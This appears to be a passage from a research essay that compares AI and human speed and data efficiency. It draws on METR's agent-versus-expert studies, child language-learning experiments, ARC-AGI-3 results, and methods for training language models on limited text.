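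This is close to a pure speed-up, since the same model does the same kind of reasoning on faster hardware. Whole tasks sped up less than the writing did. In Cerebras's own tests, the fast version finished professional assignments 5.6 times faster than the standard one, and hard exam questions 6.9 times faster. If the model wrote 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law implies that writing tokens had taken up 88 percent of the standard version's time on the assignments and 92 percent on the exam questions. Even writing tokens instantly would then speed up the assignments only about 9 times and the exam questions about 13 times. These limits would be higher if the model averaged less than its top speed. Cerebras also sells fast chips, so it has an interest in choosing tasks that show large gains.

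Comparisons between services can show larger speedups. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reported that Cerebras chips answered a coding request with the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 in 5.6 seconds, compared with 163.7 seconds on the developer's own service. That is 29 times faster, partly because the developer's service was slow.

### Converting tokens into human speed

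Eighty tokens a second is about 3,600 words a minute. How much faster that is than a person depends on the person's task. The table below compares four machine speeds with a lecturer who speaks 160 words a minute, a typist who copies 120, and a writer who finishes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day.

| System | Tokens per second | Times faster than the lecturer | Times faster than the typist | Times faster than the writer |
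|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, ordinary service | 80 | 23 | 30 | 1,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | 750 | 210 | 280 | 16,000 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,200 | 340 | 450 | 26,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on custom hardware | 17,000 | 4,800 | 6,400 | 370,000 |

The last column is the least fair to people, because the writer spends most of the day thinking, checking and deleting. Current models also reason before they answer, in text the reader never sees. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* measured a wait of 214 seconds before the first word of the answer, which is enough time to generate about 17,000 tokens at 79 tokens a second. If the model then wrote a 1,000-word answer, the whole job would take a little under four minutes, and its speed advantage over the writer would fall from 1,700 times to about 125 times.

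OpenAI arrived at a similar ratio for whole tasks in 2025, when it introduced GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as legal briefs and engineering plans. Experts took about seven hours per task on average, and OpenAI estimated that the leading models were roughly 100 times faster. That estimate included only the models' running time, not the time someone would need to check the work and redo the parts that were wrong.

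Measured by computation per second, the models are slower than people. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and that the language models of the time used 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token. The brain would therefore have enough capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. At 80 tokens a second, the model does between 1 and 8 percent as much computing as the brain. Erdil concludes that there is no meaningful sense in which the models think faster than we do. This seems too strong, because someone waiting for a contract cares when it arrives, not how much computation it took. But the comparison does show that a machine can write faster than a person while doing less computation per second, though estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain.

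So the same model can be 100 times slower than a person, 23 times faster or 1,700 times faster. A strict measure of speed-up would compare how long a person and a model take to complete the same chain of thought, but nobody can yet match a person's thoughts to a model's tokens. The best available substitute is to compare times on whole tasks, though a model can also finish a task sooner by finding a shorter way to do it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes about 40 minutes per task on a computer-use test, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and also scores higher. It gives no human times for the same tasks, so the model's speed on them can't be compared with a person's.

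### When people catch up

In 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared AI systems with human experts given the same problems and the same amount of time. Their study, *RE-Bench*, used seven open-ended problems in AI research, such as making a piece of code run faster, and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With two hours for each problem, the best AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves) scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. With 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

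The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times faster than the experts, which helps explain their early lead. The agents ran out of improvements sooner, while people kept using what they had learned. The best agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are now very old models, so the time people took to catch up in 2024 does not indicate how long they would take today.

In July 2026 METR introduced a measure based on the crossing point. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human worker, each given that amount, would achieve equal improvements. On smaller budgets, the agent would achieve more. Measuring money instead of hours makes it possible to include the cost of experiments and to compare a person's salary with the cost of an agent's tokens.

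METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR calculated that each further 1 percent reduction takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates from the submitted code. It then had six models try to improve on a recent record of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100s for experiments.

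When METR repeated the measurements, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the most, by about 1.5 percent in total, while GPT-5.5 improved by about 1 percent. At METR's rate, people could have gained 4 percent for $10,000.

An improvement of 1.5 percent corresponds to about 24 hours of human work, or three working days, and the agent had five days to run continuously. So a model that generates text dozens of times faster than people had little or no speed advantage on this task. The agent spent much of its budget on experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR attributes some of this spending to its own set-up, which kept the chips available at all times and gave the agents no reason to economize.

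The horizons are uncertain for several other reasons. They depend on the assumed human cost of each percent. If 1 percent costs people $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. At $1,000, GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 with a horizon of $160, though it is behind at the two higher costs. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed gain, and called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". Records in the contest already included some work by AI, so the easiest improvements for agents may already have been made.

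An agent that beats a person at a budget of $1,000 does not necessarily beat a person with $10,000 when it is run ten times. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low apples picks them quickly, but then none are left within reach for a second run. An agent that could reach everything people can would have no horizon, because its returns would never fall below theirs. METR would then count that kind of research as automated.

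Newer models do keep improving with more machine time. In METR's runs, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of the budget added a roughly similar amount. Artificial Analysis tested models from autumn 2026 at several levels of reasoning effort, and the results look similar. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting, which cost $0.98 per task, 52 at a middle setting for $3.46, and 58 at the highest for $10.04. The first extra $2.48 added 17 points and the next $6.58 added six. Claude Fable 5.1 scored a point lower at its highest setting than at the one below, though a single point could be chance.

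The strongest models are now among the slowest to finish. In a later version of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.2 came first with a score of 65, and took 41.5 minutes and cost $26.54 per task. Developers seem to be using much of the gain in speed for longer reasoning, which is sensible as long as the answers improve. A faster chip may therefore give customers better answers after the same wait.

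### Markets too fast for people

On stock exchanges, programs have traded faster than people for many years. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson et al., 2013) reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in stock prices from 2006 to 2011, or about 14 per trading day, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. In a crash, a stock's price fell at least ten times without rising in between, by more than 0.8 percent in total, and a spike was the same pattern upwards.

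Johnson and colleagues cited evidence that even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that the king is in danger. Market crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds, and spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds, were much more common than longer ones, and their sizes followed a different pattern. The researchers concluded that at these timescales the market changes from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone. In their model, many programs with few strategies and little time to process information tend to place the same order at once, which moves the price sharply.

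This explanation is an inference, because the records contain prices but not the reasons for the trades. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, put much of the blame on single large orders that traders send to several exchanges at once. Either way, the price had moved and often recovered before any human trader could respond.

Trading programs are this fast because they mostly apply simple rules to a few numbers, as a calculator does. In 650 milliseconds, a leading language model in ordinary service writes about 50 tokens, or three lines of text, and usually has not begun its answer. The small model on Taalas's chip could write 11,000 tokens in that time.

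## Studies of how much data people and machines need

Language models write faster than people, but they need far more text to learn to write well. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the total at about 100 million by age twelve. A training set of 30 trillion tokens contains about 22 trillion words, which is 110,000 times the adult's total and 220,000 times the child's.

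Patel believes that the largest training sets run to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he puts the gap at close to a millionfold. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, Flapping Airplanes, a startup that wants to build models that learn more like people, thinks people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. The company has raised $180 million to close the gap, so it has some reason to prefer a large estimate. The founder of a second startup, Core Automation, hopes to build models that need 100 times less data. Even if he succeeded, people would still be at least 1,000 times more data-efficient by Flapping Airplanes' estimate.

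These figures compare how much people and models read, not how much they need to read to reach the same level of skill. A frontier model can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and Finnish grammar, and no single adult learned all of that from 200 million words. The model also fails at some things that most adults find easy. Researchers can study how much a machine needs by training a model on as many words as a child gets and measuring how good it becomes.

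### Models with a child's share of words

In the main divisions of the BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest since 2023, researchers train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best entries and some related models on tests of grammar.

Most of these tests use minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs on the hill bark" and "The dogs on the hill barks." A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. On BLiMP, a test with 67,000 pairs, the best model chose correctly 81 percent of the time after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent, and their pooled answers score 96 percent.

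On ordinary grammar, the gap in skill is only a few points. If a machine really needed 100,000 times as much text to learn grammar, a model trained on about as many words as a child hears should have done much worse. But part of the winning model's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style articles written by a much larger language model, so it learned indirectly from the larger model's training data. Models in the contest also usually go through their text several times. Bazin and colleagues object that a child hears each sentence once, while the contest's organisers reply that people can keep learning from remembered speech.

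Models do much worse on the constructions that linguists care about most. To turn "The man who is tall is sleeping" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner following the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would ask, "Is the man who tall is sleeping?" Children hardly ever make this mistake, although they rarely hear sentences that would show the simpler rule is wrong. GPT-2, a small, old language model, did barely better than guessing on question formation at every training set size up to 50 million words, and it did no better with 50 million than with 10 million. By one estimate, children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

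Bazin and colleagues conclude that models trained on 100 million words or fewer don't consistently reach human level on any of the grammar tests. They take this to show only that nobody has yet built a model that learns grammar from a realistic amount of speech without innate rules, not that children are born with such rules. The type of training text also mattered surprisingly little. GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score from 4.3 million words of conversation with children as from the same amount of Wikipedia.

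For *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026), a team at Stanford University trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard at home. Twenty English-speaking families had made the recordings from the child's point of view when the children were between 6 and 36 months old. The team trained a separate model on each family's transcripts, and others on mixtures of families. Each family supplied 142,000 tokens on average and 726,000 at most, for a total of 2.8 million.

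| Training data for GPT-2 (small version) | Grammar test | World knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 | 55.2% | 50.2% |
| Largest single family | 58.1% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 67.1% | 50.1% |

Guessing would earn 50 percent on both tests. Grammar improved with more data, but knowledge of the world, such as whether a described event is plausible, didn't. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a model trained only on a toddler's transcripts gets no visual data, such as video of a cup falling. The transcripts also contain far fewer words than a child hears growing up. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) says children usually hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. At those rates, a child would hear as many words as the twenty families' transcripts contain in 2 to 21 months.

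A follow-up, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026), trained 144 models on samples of 100,000 words from 16 children's homes. Each child's models predicted new speech from the same home better than speech from other homes, by 0.77 bits a word on average. About 95 percent of that advantage came from words missing from a model's training text, which can include names and household terms. A program that only counts runs of up to five words gave largely the same results as the neural networks for which homes resembled each other. With so little text, the models' advantage on speech from the same home seems to come mostly from vocabulary.

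### Children learn faster as they go

Frank studied how children's learning changes with experience, using vocabulary checklists that the parents of 1,841 children had filled in at least three times each. The children were between 8 and 36 months old and were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow with age as

odds = c × t^κ,

where t is the child's age, c depends on the child and the word, and κ (kappa) measures acceleration. If κ is 1, every hearing of a word counts the same whenever it comes, and a child who has heard speech for twice as long has twice the odds. A κ above 1 means that later hearings count for more.

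The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If a child has an even chance of saying a certain word at 20 months, then at 22 months, with 10 percent more experience, the chance would be 52 percent with a κ of 1 and 74 percent with a κ of 11. Frank gives the example of a toddler who may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later can hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

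He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard, and measured how quickly they learned each word. The models' κ was close to 1, with no sign of acceleration. He got the same result whether he followed one model through its training or trained new models on larger and larger samples.

Frank's result suggests that no single ratio describes the gap. A child's first words take thousands of examples, and most of the child's advantage appears later, when new words need only a few. Part of this acceleration probably has nothing to do with language. The t in the formula is age, and between one and three a child's memory, hearing and control of the tongue all improve, while GPT-2 stays the same size throughout training. Frank's evidence can't separate this growth from another possible cause he lists, which is that children learn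 how to learn, using the words and grammar they already have to work out what a new word means.

### Evolution as earlier training

People who think the gap is exaggerated usually object that the count of human data starts too late. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a model starts training with random parameters.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained model. He puts it at three gigabytes, which allows a byte for each of its roughly three billion letters. Each letter is one of only four, so two bits are enough to store it, and the genome fits into 750 megabytes. A frontier model takes terabytes, thousands of times more. Patel concludes that evolution probably found good settings for learning and good goals to learn towards, and that the equivalent of training still happens within one lifetime.

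This rules out the idea that babies inherit anything like a finished set of parameters. But a prior can save a lot of data without being large, and the genome has room for more information than the language a person takes in by adulthood. At about one bit per character, those 200 million words contain about 1.2 billion bits, while the genome has room for six billion. Only 1 to 2 percent of the genome codes for proteins, and nobody knows how much of the rest affects learning, so the useful part may be well below a billion bits. Still, evolution could have supplied a significant part of what a child needs to know to learn a language.

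Patel's second reply doesn't depend on the genome. Even if the trillions of tokens only make up for what evolution gives people, a trained model should then learn new skills from as little data as an educated adult needs. An adult programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies, he says, hire at least hundreds of experts to write sample answers and marking schemes for each professional skill they want a model to have. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training may try each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

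### The senses as uncounted data

Children also see, hear and touch things, which the count of words leaves out. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes had sent the brain 57 times as much data as a large model's training text contained. *Dissolving* corrects his figures. Measurements of guinea pig retinas suggest that each fibre of the optic nerve carries about 10 bits a second, where LeCun assumed 80, and the two eyes see mostly the same things. The post estimates a total of about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 million billion bits by the age of twelve.

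The size of the gap then depends almost entirely on what one counts. With a training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about four bits of information each, the answers are:

| What counts as a person's data | Amount | Model's text compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Words up to adulthood (Patel) | 200 million tokens | 200,000 times as much |
| Words and senses up to adulthood (Patel) | Tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | Hundreds to thousands of times as much |
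| Signals from the eyes up to age 12 (*Dissolving*) | 2.4 million billion bits | A fifteenth as much |

Patel's figure for the senses is far lower because most of what the eyes send is repetition. Someone who sits at a desk for an hour receives billions of bits, nearly all of them predictable from the first few seconds. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern Branwen calls the raw bitrate meaningless for this reason. He adds that attempts to measure a picture's content usually arrive at a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

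Blind people provide better evidence of whether intelligence depends on the total amount of sensory data, because they learn without visual data. Byrnes thinks that vision supplies more than 99 percent of the sensory data that reaches the brain. If intelligence depended on the total, people who are blind from birth should be severely impaired, but they are about as intelligent as everyone else. He says the same of people who are both deaf and blind. Patel notes that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, with no loss of general intelligence. Gwern, however, thinks that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, though their fluid intelligence is often normal.

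This refutes the argument based on the number of bits alone. Experience outside language may still matter, because a blind child handles objects, moves about and finds out what happens when a cup tips over, and no text-only model has done anything like that. The useful part of such experience might be small in bits and still hard to get from text, which would fit the failure of the *Baby Scale* models on world knowledge.

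### The teenager and the driverless car

A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is 10 million hours, or 500,000 times as long. Patel accepts the usual objection that the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, but says the companies have still needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more data.

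Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Waymo's total driving time is only about 110 times that. At 30 miles an hour, the 10 billion miles of Tesla's customers take about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's waking life, which is within Patel's range. But neither total measures how much driving the software needed, because many of the miles come from cars that could already drive, and Waymo also trains its software on billions of miles in simulation. A driverless car also has to meet a higher standard than a new driver, who only has to pass a test. It has to cope with events so rare that most people never encounter one, and learning about them takes a lot of driving however good the learner is.

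*Dissolving* attributes much of the remaining gap to the car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at low precision, while a brain has around 150 trillion synapses. A smaller model needs more data to reach the same skill, so Tesla may be using billions of miles of driving data to compensate for a small computer.

Byrnes has a version of the driving argument that allows for the teenager's earlier life. He says that no existing general learning algorithm could drive like a person after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. If one could, somebody would surely have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

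The post's author agrees that some ideas are missing, but gives a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged version of a known method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The enlarged system would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer. Two years is still far more than 30 hours, so even by this guess, people need much less driving practice than the machine once both have had their general education.

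### A game without its clues

In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues directly measured how much people's earlier learning helps them with a new task. According to *Dissolving*, they changed how a simple video game looked without changing its rules. In the game, a figure climbs ladders and avoids monsters. One version replaced the recognisable objects with plain blocks. In others, a busy background hid which surfaces the figure could stand on, objects that worked the same way looked different, or the game was turned on its side so that gravity seemed to pull sideways.

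People finished the original game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised all the main visual clues about objects at once, people took over twenty minutes. They wandered almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising moves. Most of the changes barely affected a learning program that started from nothing, because it had no prior knowledge, such as that ladders are for climbing, to rely on. It did slow down when objects that worked the same way no longer looked similar.

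Knowing what ladders and monsters are therefore gave the human players at least a tenfold advantage in this game. Comparing a person with an untrained program on the ordinary version partly measures that knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how much of a gap of 100,000 prior knowledge explains, because people kept much of theirs even in the hardest version. For example, they still knew that objects persist when nobody is looking at them.

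### Learning an unfamiliar game in a few moves

In the opposite comparison, the machine can also use what it learned earlier. François Chollet, who defines intelligence in terms of efficient learning, helped design a test for this comparison. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players have a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and nobody tells them the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. At least two members of the public finished each game without having seen it before.

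The test counts actions, meaning moves that change the game. For each level a player completes, the score is

S = (h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is the number for a typical person who completed it. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. A cap just above the human level limits the credit for being faster. Thinking is free, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without losing a point. In terms of the earlier formula for learning time, ARC-AGI-3 measures N, the number of trials, and ignores how long each one takes.

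In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

Limited memory was much of what held models back. On the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes down between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that, with similar settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100 percent. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so this set-up arguably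 allows a fairer comparison with them.

With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and about half as many on average. By this measure, it was twice as sample-efficient as a typical person. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected a gap in efficiency to remain even after machines could finish the games.

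A ratio of two may understate the machine's advantage, because no learner can finish a level in fewer than some minimum number of moves. But Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for each game a human volunteer attempted. Training may also explain part of the rise since March, because developers have known the format since then and could have trained models on similar games. However, the foundation keeps 110 of the games private and made them unlike the public ones. It had reason to take these precautions, because on an earlier version of the test, one of Google's models used the right colour code in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code.

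A model can learn a game without changing its parameters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 75.56 percent in the foundation's contest without training on the test games. Its agents try a few actions at a time and write files that list the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out. Everything they learn about a game is in those files or in the prompt. Frieder designed the system for this contest, so its score partly reflects his ideas about how to explore a game.

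Frontier models can therefore learn efficiently in context even though they learned inefficiently in training. Starting from random parameters, a model needs perhaps 100,000 times as many words as a person, but once trained, it may need half as many moves as a person in a game that is new to both.

But the ARC-AGI-3 result covers only small tasks. People finish most of the games in a few minutes, and the rules are fixed and involve no chance. A profession takes years to learn, and its lessons may not fit into a prompt or a set of notes. If models could learn a profession as they learn these games, AI companies would have little reason to hire hundreds of experts for each skill. Frank adds that in-context learning usually appears only after far more data than any child receives, so it doesn't explain how children learn from so little.

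### Three readings of the gap

Patel concludes that people learn in a different and far more efficient way than current models. Even unlimited parameters would cut the data a model needs only about tenfold, while the gap between models and people is a factor of thousands to millions. He thinks the models can still be useful. No one would employ a person who had to read every public program on the internet to become a competent programmer, but a company can spread the cost of training a model over all its users. He expects poor sample efficiency to matter in jobs that bring new kinds of problems every day. In his essay he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

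Byrnes also thinks that the brain learns from much less data than current models do, and that researchers have not yet found algorithms like the brain's. He guesses that a machine of human ability might need only one gaming graphics card, even for its training. He bases this guess mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does, and partly on sample efficiency. He rejects the popular idea that a brain is just a very large language model, because brains keep learning all the time and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of such a model.

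*Dissolving* argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that a handful of fairly familiar improvements would close most of the rest. One is to have a system learn how its surroundings work and then practise inside that learned model, as some game-playing programs already do. The system then learns more from each real example, but does much more computing per example. The post therefore predicts that training a machine of human ability will take at least a thousand times more computing than the best consumer graphics card can supply. It adds that models could remain 100 times less data-efficient than people and still automate jobs quickly.

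Byrnes doubts that practice inside a learned model should count as sample efficiency when machines are compared with people. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he would care about that number even if all but a hundred had taken place inside such a model. A machine can rehearse for a thousand years between two real examples. People also rehearse in their heads, but they take in little else while they do it, so rehearsal uses up part of a lifetime's experience and adds nothing to the total.

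That objection matters less for predicting what machines will do. A system that learns surgery from ten real operations and a million imagined ones still needs only ten patients. The two sides disagree mainly about how much computing it takes to learn from less data. If the post is right, it will take more computing, and only organisations with large data centres will be able to do it. If Byrnes is right, a better algorithm would save both data and computing, and a great many people could run it.

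## Experiments in training machines on less data

Training experiments can show how much of the gap between people and machines researchers have already closed, and what that took. Most of this work has a practical motive, which is that text will run short before computing does. The computing that developers use for pretraining (a model's first, general training on text) grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3 percent. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how good a model they could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing. They allowed themselves 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which is somewhat less than Patel thinks a person hears and reads by adulthood.

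### Getting more out of the same text

The obvious way to use more computing is to go through the text repeatedly. The first four passes are worth nearly as much as fresh text. After too many, the model starts to memorise its sentences, and its predictions of unseen text get worse, which researchers call overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models to measure the damage. The simplest version of their formula adds a penalty to the scaling law:

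L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U.

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and P is a fitted constant. Each extra pass shrinks the third term as if the text were new, but it also raises the penalty, which is larger for a large model on a small text. In a more detailed version of the formula, each extra pass does more harm than the one before. It can therefore be better to spend computing on a larger model than on more passes. After three passes over 500 million tokens, a model with 2.2 billion parameters was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 17.7 equally likely ones. For a model with 700 million parameters that made ten passes, using slightly more computing, the equivalent figure was 20.4.

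Kim and colleagues ran into the same problem. With the usual training settings, and the best number of passes over the data for each size, their model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they could reach was 3.75.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps moving it away from zero. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual strength. Lovelace and colleagues found that even ten times the usual strength cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. Increasing the strength takes almost no computing, since it only means changing one number in the training program.

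With strong weight decay, larger models were better again. Their loss closely followed the curve

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters, so doubling the size roughly halves the distance to 3.43.

Kim and colleagues did better still with an ensemble, a group of models trained separately from different random starting points, whose predictions are averaged. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the 3.43 that the curve predicts for a single model of infinite size. One explanation is that a single model tends to rely on one of several useful clues in the text, while separately trained models rely on different ones. This may also be why the best ensembles used models that overfitted a little, trained with twice the passes over the data and half the weight decay that worked best for a single model.

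| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes, best model size | 3.75 | None (baseline) |
| Strong weight decay, one infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29-fold |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17-fold |

### How to measure an infinite ensemble

The last two rows are asymptotes, the levels that fitted curves approach but never reach, because nobody can train infinitely many models. For single models, the team trained four sizes, fitted a curve with three adjustable constants, and took the constant that remains when N is infinite as the asymptote. A curve with three adjustable constants can fit four points well even if the trend doesn't continue beyond them.

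The 5.17 figure depends on more steps. The team fitted a curve to ensembles of one to five members to estimate the loss of an infinite ensemble. They did this for four model sizes, then fitted a second curve to the four estimates to find the loss at infinite size. They fitted a third curve to the baseline recipe's results at four amounts of text to estimate how much text the baseline would need to reach that loss. Errors in each fit carry over to the next.

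Random variation between runs seems to be a minor problem. When the team repeated the single-model runs with different random starts, the asymptotes moved by at most 0.02. An error of that size in the final asymptote of 3.17 would change the data saving from 5.17-fold to about 4.8 or 5.5. The bigger risk is that the curves bend beyond the models the team trained. Without extrapolation to infinity, the data saving was 2.09-fold for the best single model and 3.75-fold for an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models.

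It is also unclear whether the saving holds at the scale of a frontier model. The fits predict roughly the same saving for any amount of text, but the experiments stopped at 1.6 billion tokens, and a training set of 30 trillion tokens is nearly 20,000 times larger.

An ensemble takes a lot of computation to use as well as to train, because every member has to process every token. The team largely solved this by having an ensemble of eight models generate text and then training one small model on that text together with the original text. The small model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage. Even when the generated text came from a single model, a new model of the same size trained on it outperformed the first, although neither had any information from outside the original text.

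The team's largest figure, 17.5-fold, comes from mathematics. They continued training Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the whole collection averaged 39.2 percent. But that single model used settings from an earlier paper. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text had by itself raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, and it might have helped the larger run too. Some of the 17.5-fold gain is therefore probably due to the larger run's poorer settings.

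### The price of a tenfold saving

A public contest gives a better idea of how much computing it takes to learn from less data. In *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), run by the AI research company Q Labs, entrants train models on 100 million tokens of web text to predict unseen text as well as possible. That is about 75 million words, fewer than a twelve-year-old has heard. One division sets almost no limit on computing, and another allows one hour on a machine with eight H100 chips. On 19 March, three weeks after the start, Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens.

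The company's researchers later published the losses of ordinary models trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens, in Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), *q0*. With these losses, any entry's result can be converted into a data saving. Q Labs also lists how long each entry ran and puts the price of the first, which took 47 minutes, at about $12. At that rate, the costs are as follows:

| Entry | Hours on eight H100s | Approximate cost | Data saving |
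|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 26 February | 0.8 | $12 | 3.9-fold |
| Eight models, 27 February | 6.7 | $100 | 5.2-fold |
| Ensemble, 19 March | 88 | $1,350 | 10-fold |
| Ensemble, 23 April | 272 | $4,200 | 12-fold |
| One model, 26 April | 1 | $15 | 6.1-fold |

A fourfold saving was cheap, and tripling it took about 350 times the computing. Ordinary training is far cheaper again. A small model needs about 30 seconds for one pass through 100 million tokens, so it would need five minutes for a billion. The March ensemble ran for about 1,000 times as long to do without nine-tenths of the text. (The ratio may be only a few hundred, because the best ordinary model at a billion tokens was probably larger and slower.)

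These savings look better than those of Kim and colleagues at Stanford partly because the contest uses a weaker baseline. It compares entries with models that go through their text once, while the Stanford baseline already repeated its text as often as was useful.

The last row of the table shows that better training methods, as well as more computing, can save data. In two months, contestants in the one-hour division made 19 successive improvements, such as shuffling the documents differently and having the model predict more than one token ahead. Their single model from late April beat the eight-model ensemble from February with about a seventh of the computing.

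By June, Mandal and colleagues had reached a 12.9-fold data saving with 960 passes through the text. They took the idea from Solomonoff's learner, which averages over every program that explains the data. Training many models from scratch is wasteful, so they save a copy of the same model every two passes. After saving each copy, they raise the learning rate (the size of the changes training makes to the parameters at each step) to push the model towards a different solution. Most copies also learn from the predictions of the previous copy. The researchers set each copy's weight in the average using a short calculation on separate text. With this method, 56 passes matched an ensemble of separately trained models that had used 256.

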